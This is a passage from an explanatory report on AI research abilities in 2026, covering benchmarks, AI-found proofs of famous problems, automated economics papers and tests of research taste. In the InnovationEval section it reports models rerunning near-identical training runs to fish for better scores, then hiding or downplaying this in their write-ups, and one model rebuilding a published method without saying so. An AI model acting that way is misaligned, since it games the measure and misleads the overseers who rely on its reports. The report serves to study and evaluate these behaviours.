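By October the leading models had improved, and GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 final answers right on TheoPhysEval, the physics test described earlier, for under $3 each. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for the hardest problems they could think of in their areas, with answers that are easy to check but hard to guess. Most are what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result with known techniques. Supervisors often give such problems to graduate students starting research.

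One problem is to calculate a Page time, roughly when information starts to come out of a black hole. Physicists can find it by comparing the areas of two surfaces. One passes through the black hole's horizon, and its area grows with time. The other ends on a brane, a kind of wall in the space, and its area stays fixed. The Page time is when the growing area equals the fixed one. For example, if the areas started at 10 and 16 and the first grew by 2 per unit of time, the Page time would be 3.

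The hard part is calculating the areas, because the equations for the surfaces have no exact solution and are ill-behaved at the end points. Suvrat Raju and his co-authors had published a similar calculation in five dimensions, but the problem is set in four. Raju needed about a day to adapt the earlier work, and he and his colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several days. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved the problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the published paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

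The contributors agreed not to publish their answers in the near future, and the team also ran every agent without web search. Astra's score fell from 49 to 46 without search, while Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. An automated review found no sign that any agent had escaped its sandbox to reach the internet. Contamination is still possible, because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, and those conversations could have leaked into training data. Agents without web search also reproduced detailed formulas from the background papers, which are public, so they have evidently memorised much of the literature. That is a legitimate advantage for a research assistant, but it makes the score a weaker test of reasoning.

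Each agent attempted the set only once. If the 50 problems were a random sample from a larger pool, a score of 49 would be consistent with a true success rate between about 89% and nearly 100%. Other physics tests have also had problems with their answer keys. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade leading benchmarks and concluded that many apparent failures came from faulty evaluation and that frontier models had nearly reached the maximum score.

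A test that grades only final answers doesn't check the argument. An agent can reach the right number by a method that would fail in the next case, or with a gap like those the First Proof referees found. The agent is also given a question that somebody has already turned into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues say that this step comes late in physics research, after someone has built a theory and worked out what questions to ask about it. In their experience, agents are also bad at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. They had seen no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an agent working alone.

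### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions to reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that they do. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, then shrinks and speeds up without limit, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

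*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's staff chose the problem and steered the work. On 1 September they heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. They assigned agents running an unreleased model to all the open problems, with separate groups trying to prove and disprove the usual conjecture about Navier–Stokes. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from the other prize problems, gave them this solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing it in Lean, which checked every step.

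The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, on Navier–Stokes. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million, more than two million times the average cost of one of Astra's physics answers.

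The agents also relied on human ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singularities by combining infinitely many well-behaved layers of fluid motion. Their construction needed a rough outside force, but the prize problem required a smooth one. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the pair the heroes of the story.

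Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had meanwhile used several AI models to take the same step for fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster had put drafts into OpenAI's coding tool and asked whether the company had benefited from them. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and it recognises that the pair reached that result first. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, also with heavy AI assistance, that a Navier–Stokes fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Terence Tao described the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

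### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of this number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He had guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). This doesn't make clear how they divided the work, and nobody seems to have published how many agents or how much computation the proof took. In an earlier attempt, staff asked Claude to work on the hypothesis. It couldn't find a proof but found another new result, which Anthropic describes as an "unintended byproduct". Claude then volunteered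 to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

The November proof was 17 million lines of Lean and took up more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Nobody could have checked it by reading it. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how people checked it by computer. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had already vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the result.

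The community certified the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis one day after its release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker went through the whole proof in under half an hour.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

With the textbook method, doubling the size of two square matrices makes multiplying them take eight times as much work. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that reduces this factor to seven. Computer scientists describe the best possible method by an exponent $\omega$, where doubling the size multiplies the work by about $2^\omega$. Many expected $\omega$ to be 2, which would give a factor of four. By 2024 the best known methods had an exponent of about 2.371, or a factor of 5.2. An internal OpenAI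 model has now proved that $\omega$ is exactly 9/4, so the true factor is about 4.76.

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts the history of the proof, which came in two parts. On 2 October OpenAI released a proof that matrix multiplication methods can reach an exponent of 9/4. On 24 November it released a 111-page proof that they can't do better. The second proof starts by supposing that a faster method exists. One could then use it repeatedly to shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate theorem limits how small such networks can be, so the faster method can't exist. There seems to be no public information about who chose the problem or how much computation it took.

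People checked the first part in the traditional way, by proving it again. Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the result from complex numbers to every number system of the relevant kind. By 27 October, Shpilka (2026) had written an explanation for other researchers, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. For the full result, OpenAI supplied a Lean proof that the exponent is 9/4 for methods that add, subtract and multiply. The paper's theorem also allows division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that division makes no difference to the exponent over infinite number systems.

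### How these results compare with a doctoral student's work

No adviser would expect a doctoral student to solve any of these three problems, even with years to work and plenty of help. Professional mathematicians had worked on all three for decades, so more students would probably not have settled them. The best AI systems therefore clearly exceed the doctoral-student standard at solving problems, even though a single student doesn't have 10,000 assistants and several million dollars. It is unclear whether they got there by a capability jump in the sense defined earlier, because nobody had measured a trend on problems like these.

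Specialists had seen signs of this early in the year. In *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, the physicist Krys assesses a GPT-5.2 result in the exact specialty of his doctorate. Human physicists had spotted a loophole in a textbook argument that certain particle interactions never happen. GPT-5.2 Pro then guessed a simple formula for these interactions, and an internal version of the model spent about 12 hours proving it. Krys considered the simplification PhD-level work, but put his chance of finding the proof without strong help below 5%. He also admitted he would never have looked for the loophole.

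Models still fail to solve most open problems. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tested seven model configurations on 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 14%. This figure is rough because AI models graded the answers without reference solutions. A student who solved one open problem in seven would be extraordinary, but the famous proofs are the best results from many more attempts. OpenAI's agents initially tried every open Millennium problem in September and solved one.

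Solving a problem that someone else has posed also differs from starting a new line of research. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa developed a new approach before most people in their field thought it promising, and two teams using AI then carried it further. Bernhard Riemann and Strassen gave later mathematicians questions and methods that lasted for generations. Astra's theorem in econometrics answered a question that two economists had already formulated. Abouzaid and colleagues think finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving results, but they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it. It will become clear over the next few years whether the new proofs contain ideas that other people build on.

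The matrix proof may contain an important result that OpenAI overlooked. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the theorem about testing lists for repeated words answered an open question from the 1970s, and that two outside mathematicians were the first to notice. If so, the model proved the result without being asked to, but people still had to recognise its importance.

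### What the Fields medallists objected to

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They also argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

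Proving a conjecture is a good proxy for understanding it only while the two go together. In the past, anyone who proved a famous conjecture had to develop ideas that explained why it was true, and other mathematicians could learn those ideas by reading the proof. But with the Riemann proof, mathematicians knew for certain after a day of checking that the hypothesis was true, while at first hardly any of them could have said why.

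Understanding can come after a proof. Mathematicians found new proofs of OpenAI's faster matrix method within weeks. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam also showed that its type of argument could never get below 9/4, a limit the original proof had not explained. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a version of only 76,000 lines existed within five days of the first Riemann proof. That is less than half a percent of the original length, though still far too long to read comfortably. Even an unreadable proof is useful, because people can stop looking for a counterexample and look for an explanation instead.

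But somebody has to do this work, and competition leaves less time for it. Buckmaster and Alpöge wanted to turn their proof about fluids without viscosity into a readable paper, but they published early after word of their progress reached OpenAI. Quanta Magazine quotes Buckmaster's apology for a paper that "can only be described as AI slop". The reply shows that mathematicians can learn from machine proofs but does not address the medallists' complaint about companies racing to produce them.

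## What happens when a model must carry a study from idea to finished paper?

The famous proofs of 2026 solved problems that somebody had already stated, and a computer could check the answers. Most research lacks these advantages, and an empirical study in economics usually has neither. The researcher has to turn a broad topic into a question, choose data, write code, argue that one thing caused another, and decide what the result means. Any of these steps can fail even if the others go well.

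### How a convincing study can be wrong

Suppose an agent studies whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs. The government raises the wage everywhere at the start of 2025, so the agent compares towns where many people earn little with towns where few do. These invented figures show the share of adults in work:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-wage towns | 71.0% | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| High-wage towns | 74.5% | 75.0% | 75.5% |

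Between 2024 and 2025, employment fell by one point in low-wage towns and rose by half a point in the others. The agent concludes that the higher minimum wage cut employment by 1.5 points. But the gap between the two groups had also widened by 1.5 points the year before, when the minimum wage didn't change, so the causal claim has no support even though the data are real and the arithmetic is right.

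The other steps can fail just as quietly. If the agent takes its data only from firms that existed in all three years, it misses every job lost when a firm closed. If it joins two files incorrectly, it may double-count people who moved house. It can also misread a correct result. If one adult in ten in the low-wage towns had a minimum-wage job, a true loss of 1.5 percentage points could mean that 15% of those jobs disappeared, yet the abstract might call the effect "modest".

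These failures compound like the errors in a 40-step derivation, but they are harder to notice. A bad comparison still produces a normal-looking table of results, without a crash to alert the agent to the problem.

Good writing makes this harder to spot. A student who is confused about a method usually writes a confused section about it, and an adviser learns to look there. A model can write just as smoothly about a bad method as a good one. Penn State reports that Velikov and Novy-Marx searched company accounts and found more than 30,000 signals that might predict which shares would do well. If none of them worked, about 1,500 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance. They applied stricter checks, including comparisons with 200 known anomalies, before using AI to mass-produce papers about the results. Without such checks, someone could have used AI to write a fluent paper,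 complete with a theory, about each fluke.

Models do much better when people have already chosen the question, the data and the method, as in the replication workflow of Schwartz and colleagues. Brodeur and colleagues found that AI-led teams using older models reproduced only 37% of published results and caught fewer errors than human teams. More recently, Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues had AI reproduce 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. According to the *Economist* article that Cowen quotes, AI and human work caused roughly equal shares of the discrepancies, and the human share was larger with better models. That is partly because better models make fewer mistakes of their own. Even so, models now seem to reproduce published results fairly well.

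### A thousand automated economics papers

The Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) project leaves all of those choices to AI. David Yanagizawa-Drott's Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich launched it in February 2026 because the vast majority of policies are never rigorously evaluated (Big Muddy Blog, 2026). Even a mediocre study might be better than none.

Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes a system built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. The system generates ideas, fetches public data, writes and runs the analysis, drafts the paper and revises it in response to criticism. Eleven models from seven providers rank the ideas, review the drafts and audit the code, and no model evaluates its own work.

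Each AI paper then enters a tournament against published articles from the *American Economic Review* and *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, according to *Project APE*, an entry in a catalogue of research-automation projects. A small Gemini model compares two papers without being told which one AI wrote, and the results feed into a chess-style rating. The lab also swaps the order of the papers, since a model may favour whichever it reads first. This is a sensible way to rank papers by how good they look, but a high rating can't establish that a result is right, because a judge comparing finished papers has little chance of noticing a faulty line of code.

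In a separate error check by the lab, Yanagizawa-Drott and Olaf Willner ran their AI verifier on 1,000 APE papers. It found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them. Some of the severe errors invalidated the headline result.

For a human comparison, *The Economist* worked with Refine, the reviewing service that Toda had tried and that the economist Ben Golub co-founded. Refine randomly selected 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals in the first nine months of 2026. Several frontier models reviewed each paper thoroughly, and a human reviewer then looked over the serious errors. The reviews flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

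### Why 842 in 1,000 and one in ten are not comparable

The two rates depend on where each team drew the line between severe and lesser errors. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) quotes an earlier report that Refine was finding problems in at least a third of papers that had already been through referees at top journals. So the same tool can flag a third of papers, flag a tenth, or find dozens of issues in each, depending on what counts as a problem. It is also less damning that no APE paper was error-free, since few of the published papers can have been either.

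The checks differed too. A person looked over the serious errors in the published papers, which should have removed some false accusations. Let $\pi$ be the share of papers that really contain a severe error, $s$ the share of those papers that a check catches, and $f$ the share of sound papers that it wrongly accuses. The check then flags a share

$$r = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Suppose Refine wrongly flagged no papers but caught only a third of those with grave errors. The true rate of grave errors among published papers would then be 30%, three times the reported rate. For the APE papers to be no worse than that, their verifier would have to wrongly flag about 77% of the sound ones, even if it caught every real error. A false-positive rate that high is possible but seems unlikely. The published papers are therefore probably more reliable, unless the two teams meant very different things by a serious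 error. How much more reliable is unknown, particularly as Toda's experiments showed that AI checkers can miss subtle mistakes.

Selection matters even more for a comparison with students. The 100 journal papers had been through seminars, refereeing and several revisions, and the journals had rejected many others. The 1,000 APE papers had not been screened in this way. A fairer comparison would use first drafts by doctoral students, but nobody seems to have done that.

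Some of the errors may also be easy to repair. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, and the checker could propose a correct fix for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. If APE fed its verifier's findings back to the authoring agent, the count of 842 might fall a lot. But a wrong formula is much easier to fix than a comparison that could never have identified the effect, so the remaining errors would probably be the more serious ones.

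### Are the ideas worse, or the execution?

Another study, which the *Economist* article also cites, compared APE papers with published ones and found that they differed mostly in ideas, not execution. This is hard to reconcile with severe errors in 842 papers. The study may have judged execution by reading the papers, which would miss most errors in the code or data. Or the published papers may contain more errors of execution than their authors think. Either way, removing every error from the APE papers wouldn't make them publishable in a top journal.

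Machine-learning models often perform poorly on cases unlike those they learned from, and Michele Zampa (2026), of the Geneva Graduate Institute, asked whether AI agents have the same trouble with research. He placed each paper's abstract on a map built from a large collection of economics abstracts, where abstracts with similar meanings are close together. A paper in a crowded part of the map has a large literature to draw on. An AI referee graded 981 AI papers and 41 human ones on criteria such as the novelty of the question and whether the paper acknowledged its limitations. The AI papers scored higher in crowded areas than in sparse ones, while the human papers scored equally well across the map.

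That would be a weakness, because important questions are often in areas where little has been written. But 41 papers are too few to establish that human performance is flat, and selection could also produce this pattern. If journals accept a paper on an obscure subject only when it is unusually good, the weak human papers from thinly studied fields are missing from the comparison. The AI result doesn't have this problem, but it depends on an AI referee that may favour familiar kinds of work.

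Agents in other fields have had similar trouble with novelty. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent produced five revised papers, choosing each question itself, without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers favourably or as borderline for a workshop, but below main-conference standard, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality.

### Jason Furman's 90-page paper

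Since August, Jason Furman has been running Paperwright, a system he built himself. Given a topic, sometimes a single word, it picks a question, finds data, runs the analysis, writes the paper and sends it to its own AI referees. In *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman*, Furman (2026) describes typing one sentence on 18 November to ask what Britain's minimum wage increase had done to jobs, incomes and poverty. Three hours later, after teaching a class and eating lunch, he had a 90-page paper.

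Scott Wallsten, who interviewed him, said that a year earlier such a paper would have taken a trained economist several months, probably with a research assistant. So the gain in speed is large, even if somebody spends a week checking the result.

Furman told Irwin in October that AI was better at replacing routine analysis than at producing groundbreaking ideas, but that each new version of the models changes what counts as routine. Irwin thought the samples would not win a young economist tenure but were remarkably competent for so little human effort.

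Furman's confidence in fact-checked output is compatible with the APE verifier's results, because a fact-checking agent could confirm every number in the table about low-wage and high-wage towns and still miss the bad comparison. Britain's minimum wage applies to the whole country, so any study of it needs an indirect comparison of this sort, and the value of that comparison depends on whether the groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Furman has posted five of Paperwright's papers so that others can judge them, which is more useful than anyone's opinion.

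Wallsten raised a problem that would remain even if the papers were sound. Congress and government agencies rely on studies, and every side in a debate may soon be able to produce competent-looking ones overnight. An interest group could run an AI system 20 times with different data and methods, then publish the version it likes without mentioning the other 19, which is selective reporting.

### Two unpublished questions in AI research

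Selective reporting also weakens the popular test of submitting AI-written papers to a conference. If reviewers accept one weak paper in ten, somebody who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance to announce. Conference decisions are noisy even for human work. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees assess the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

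Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a better test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the main question from a good unpublished paper, gave it to an agent, and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a NeurIPS submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

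They did this twice. One question concerned the structure of "personas", the characters a language model can take on, and how well people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model for tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was prepared for. In each case, Claude Opus 4.8 ran in a harness called OpenClaw for up to six days, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 to spend on model use, separate credits for experiments, and full access to the web. The authors gave these grades:

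| | Personas | Tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering surprisingly well. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. People fixed one bug in the harness, but the agents overcame every other technical obstacle themselves.

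The agents also began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' early ones. But they tested these ideas on small artificial or hand-picked data sets and dropped any that failed. This is a bad way to choose, because if an idea is right but an experiment has only a 30% chance of showing it, a researcher who trusts the experiment will discard the idea 70% of the time. The agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses, so repeated quick rejections left them with their least interesting ideas. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

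In the study about tables of data, the agent tried a few signals, found that they didn't work, and then argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". David Africa graded the other paper and found its methods "bizarre".

AI reviews didn't make either paper acceptable. Each agent could call on an AI reviewer that saw only the finished PDF, and in fifteen rounds the reviewer never recommended acceptance. Both papers also ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The AI reviewer raised many of the objections that human experts later made, along with trivial ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to run a different experiment or start over. They had the time and money to do so. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared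 its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. This suggests that adding AI referees to a system like Paperwright helps less than one might hope, unless the system can act on what they find.

Kirgis and colleagues worried that OpenClaw was limiting the model, so they repeated the study about tables of data with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. Sol improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real data set to work with. But it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. The draft again lacked a new contribution and experiments large enough to support its claims.

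The results cover only two questions and should be read with caution. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team openly acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The agents had to deliver a paper, which may have pushed them towards publishing a negative result instead of admitting they had failed. The AI reviewers did not have the graders' stake in the result, but they also recommended rejection.

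The comparison with a doctoral student is less clear. The original authors had months and far more computing power, and many good students have papers rejected by NeurIPS. A proper comparison would give a student the same six days. But the agents made their worst decisions early and stopped with resources left, so lack of time doesn't explain much. A strong student would probably have started to doubt the whole approach after several rejections in a row.

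Newer models have since replaced both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Even in July, Opus 4.8 wasn't Anthropic's strongest model. Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities at frontier AI research.

### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test designed to be easier to score than a paper. It checks whether a model can invent a technique as good as one that people recently published. The published technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model in training teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

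On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements outside the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying known methods. In the full report, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, effectively no improvement. If Epoch AI used the public version of Fable 5, Anthropic's limits on its AI research abilities may have contributed to the low score.

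Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. If chance alone typically moves a run's score up or down by one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level, even if the method does nothing. The models' reasoning shows that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol omitted its own reruns from its write-up. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the earlier work behind their methods.

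This differs from the shadow evaluations, where Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating and the agents dropped attractive claims that their data didn't support. Some of the models were different, and so was the task. In InnovationEval a model had to raise a score and could do so by luck, whereas the agents writing papers had to satisfy a sceptical reviewer. A supervisor who judges agents by a single score should probably expect more of the behaviour seen in InnovationEval.

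Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished, but they had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 gave up on implementing it after several failed experiments. Fable 5 could not match the published result even when given the original paper. So coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle, and the successful engineering in the shadow evaluations doesn't mean that agents can make any known method work.

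The human standard here is demanding because Epoch AI chose a method that had succeeded. Many researchers use just as much computing time on ideas that lead nowhere, and their attempts don't become benchmarks. Sol's 15% measures it against a good published result, whereas a typical doctoral student with the same 3,000 hours might well have achieved nothing.

Agents look far stronger when the goal is to improve a fixed metric by any method. The company Prime Intellect had models compete to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models. However, none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful techniques all resembled published ones.

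### Could AI do Epoch AI's own work?

Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's weekly work, which includes planning research projects and drafting short research articles. In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own work to AI, which failed every task. A larger test in October gave six models 11 realistic tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when graded by the standards Epoch AI sets for people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

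Both models had successors by mid-November, so Epoch AI repeated the test with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are still their companies' newest models. Hong found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capability index. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's score rose sharply in a few weeks, while OpenAI's apparently did not rise. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index, which is right at the threshold calculated earlier for a capability jump.

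No model met the standard for an employee on any task. The average score can be 82% without a single pass because a research article with good charts and clean data earns most of the marks even if it misses the main finding, which makes it unusable. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, a task with a fairly definite answer.

On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The agents in the shadow evaluations had similar problems several months earlier, so these problems have persisted in newer models. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. An economist who asks a model for ten drafts therefore can't rely on the same model to choose the best one.

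## Can models choose questions worth studying?

A model that prefers its own drafts to better human ones may have the same trouble when choosing what to study. That choice depends on research taste, the skill of judging which questions and approaches are worth pursuing.

Research taste covers the choice of question and the choice of method. An economist might choose to study whether generous unemployment benefits keep people out of work, and then choose to do it by comparing people who lost their jobs just before and just after benefits rose. Researchers can be good at one kind of choice and bad at the other, and plenty of careful papers answer questions that hardly anyone cares about.

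*You can't skip exploration* describes taste as a learned feel for the value of information. Suppose study A has a 90% chance of giving a clear answer, but that answer has only a 2% chance of changing what anyone believes or does. Study B has a 40% chance of giving a clear answer, and that answer has a 25% chance of changing something. Study A then has a 1.8% chance of changing something, and study B has a 10% chance. A good choice of method raises the chance of a clear answer, but choosing between the questions requires estimating how likely each answer is to change something, which nobody can look up.

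### Why choosing questions is hard to train and measure

AI companies have improved models at mathematics and coding partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training rewards those that succeed. As Newsroom America notes, this is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as it is for a new research direction. Epoch AI found that progress has accelerated, but it warns that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, so abilities that are harder to check may not have improved as quickly.

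Economists may need ten years to find out whether a question was worth asking, and they see results only for the questions somebody pursued. If a student spends three years on a dull topic, nobody learns what the student would have found on another topic.

Researchers have therefore looked for signals that arrive sooner. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project, used how quickly a paper gathers citations, and found that models close to the frontier were "quite bad" at predicting this from summaries. The project's team suspects that citations are a flawed measure of importance. A paper can collect them for supplying a handy data set or for having famous authors.

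*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, the models chose broad directions similar to the human researchers' but fell well short of them on specific ideas and on which literature to cite. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can predict where a field is going, but a proposal that would have opened up a new subject scores badly if nobody else thought of it.

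Publication records might also serve as training data. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on records from eight social sciences, including economics and political science, that showed which tier of journal published each paper. Such a model could learn a lot about what editors like, but it would also learn their fashions, and it would have no record of good ideas that people never wrote up.

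Another option is to ask experts, but they often disagree. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare pairs of AI safety research proposals. They let the researchers discuss disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only judgements held with strong confidence. Even on the remaining 92 pairs, estimated human agreement was only 77%, and it would presumably be lower on unfiltered pairs.

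Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, chance can easily move a score by ten points either way, so the model may have been barely better than a coin toss. However, a reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 used little text for reasoning and couldn't search the web.

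Some of this disagreement may be about goals rather than facts. Whether banks can fail in a chain was a more pressing question in 2009 than in 2005, though the economics hadn't changed. A labour economist and a monetary economist can agree on everything a study would show and still disagree about whether it matters. A model can't settle such a disagreement by reasoning harder, because the answer depends partly on what a community wants to know.

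### SnyderBench

The most direct test of both kinds of choice in social science is SnyderBench, which Hall and Myers published in November 2026. They asked each of 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose a causal study of American politics that paired an important question with a credible way of answering it. As examples of good work, they gave the models summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, one of Hall's former advisers.

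The models made 15 attempts each and produced more than 260 usable proposals. The graders were AI models and doctoral candidates in American politics. They saw each AI proposal paired with a condensed version of a highly cited Snyder paper, without being told which was which. Hall and Myers picked human graders who did not know Snyder's work well, so they would be less likely to recognise it.

The graders compared each pair on identification and contribution. For identification, they chose the design that would more convincingly answer its own research question. For contribution, they chose the proposal that would teach them more about something important in American politics, assuming nobody yet knew the answers. A score of 50% means a model's proposals did as well as Snyder's papers.

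Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not. This is a weak design because the two groups usually differ in other ways. The 2026 models looked for natural experiments, in which events outside the researcher's control create groups that are nearly alike. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether holding office helps a politician win the next election can compare candidates who barely won with candidates who barely lost. The two groups should be similar in everything except whether they took office.

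GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost every model from before 2026 lost to him on design, and almost every frontier model released since January has beaten him. The newest scores appear in 杨 (2026), in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews:

| Models | Design | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9% | Not above 50% |
| Other models from before 2026 | Almost all below 50% | None above 50% |
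| OpenAI's newest models | Up to 93%, for GPT-6.2 Astra | None above 50% |
| Anthropic's newest models | Above 50%, but slightly lower than OpenAI's | Only Fable 5.1 clearly above 50% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came close to Astra on design. The two latest versions of Astra did worse on contribution than some cheaper models. So a model's skill at designing studies is a poor guide to its skill at choosing what to study.

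### Was the improvement in design sudden?

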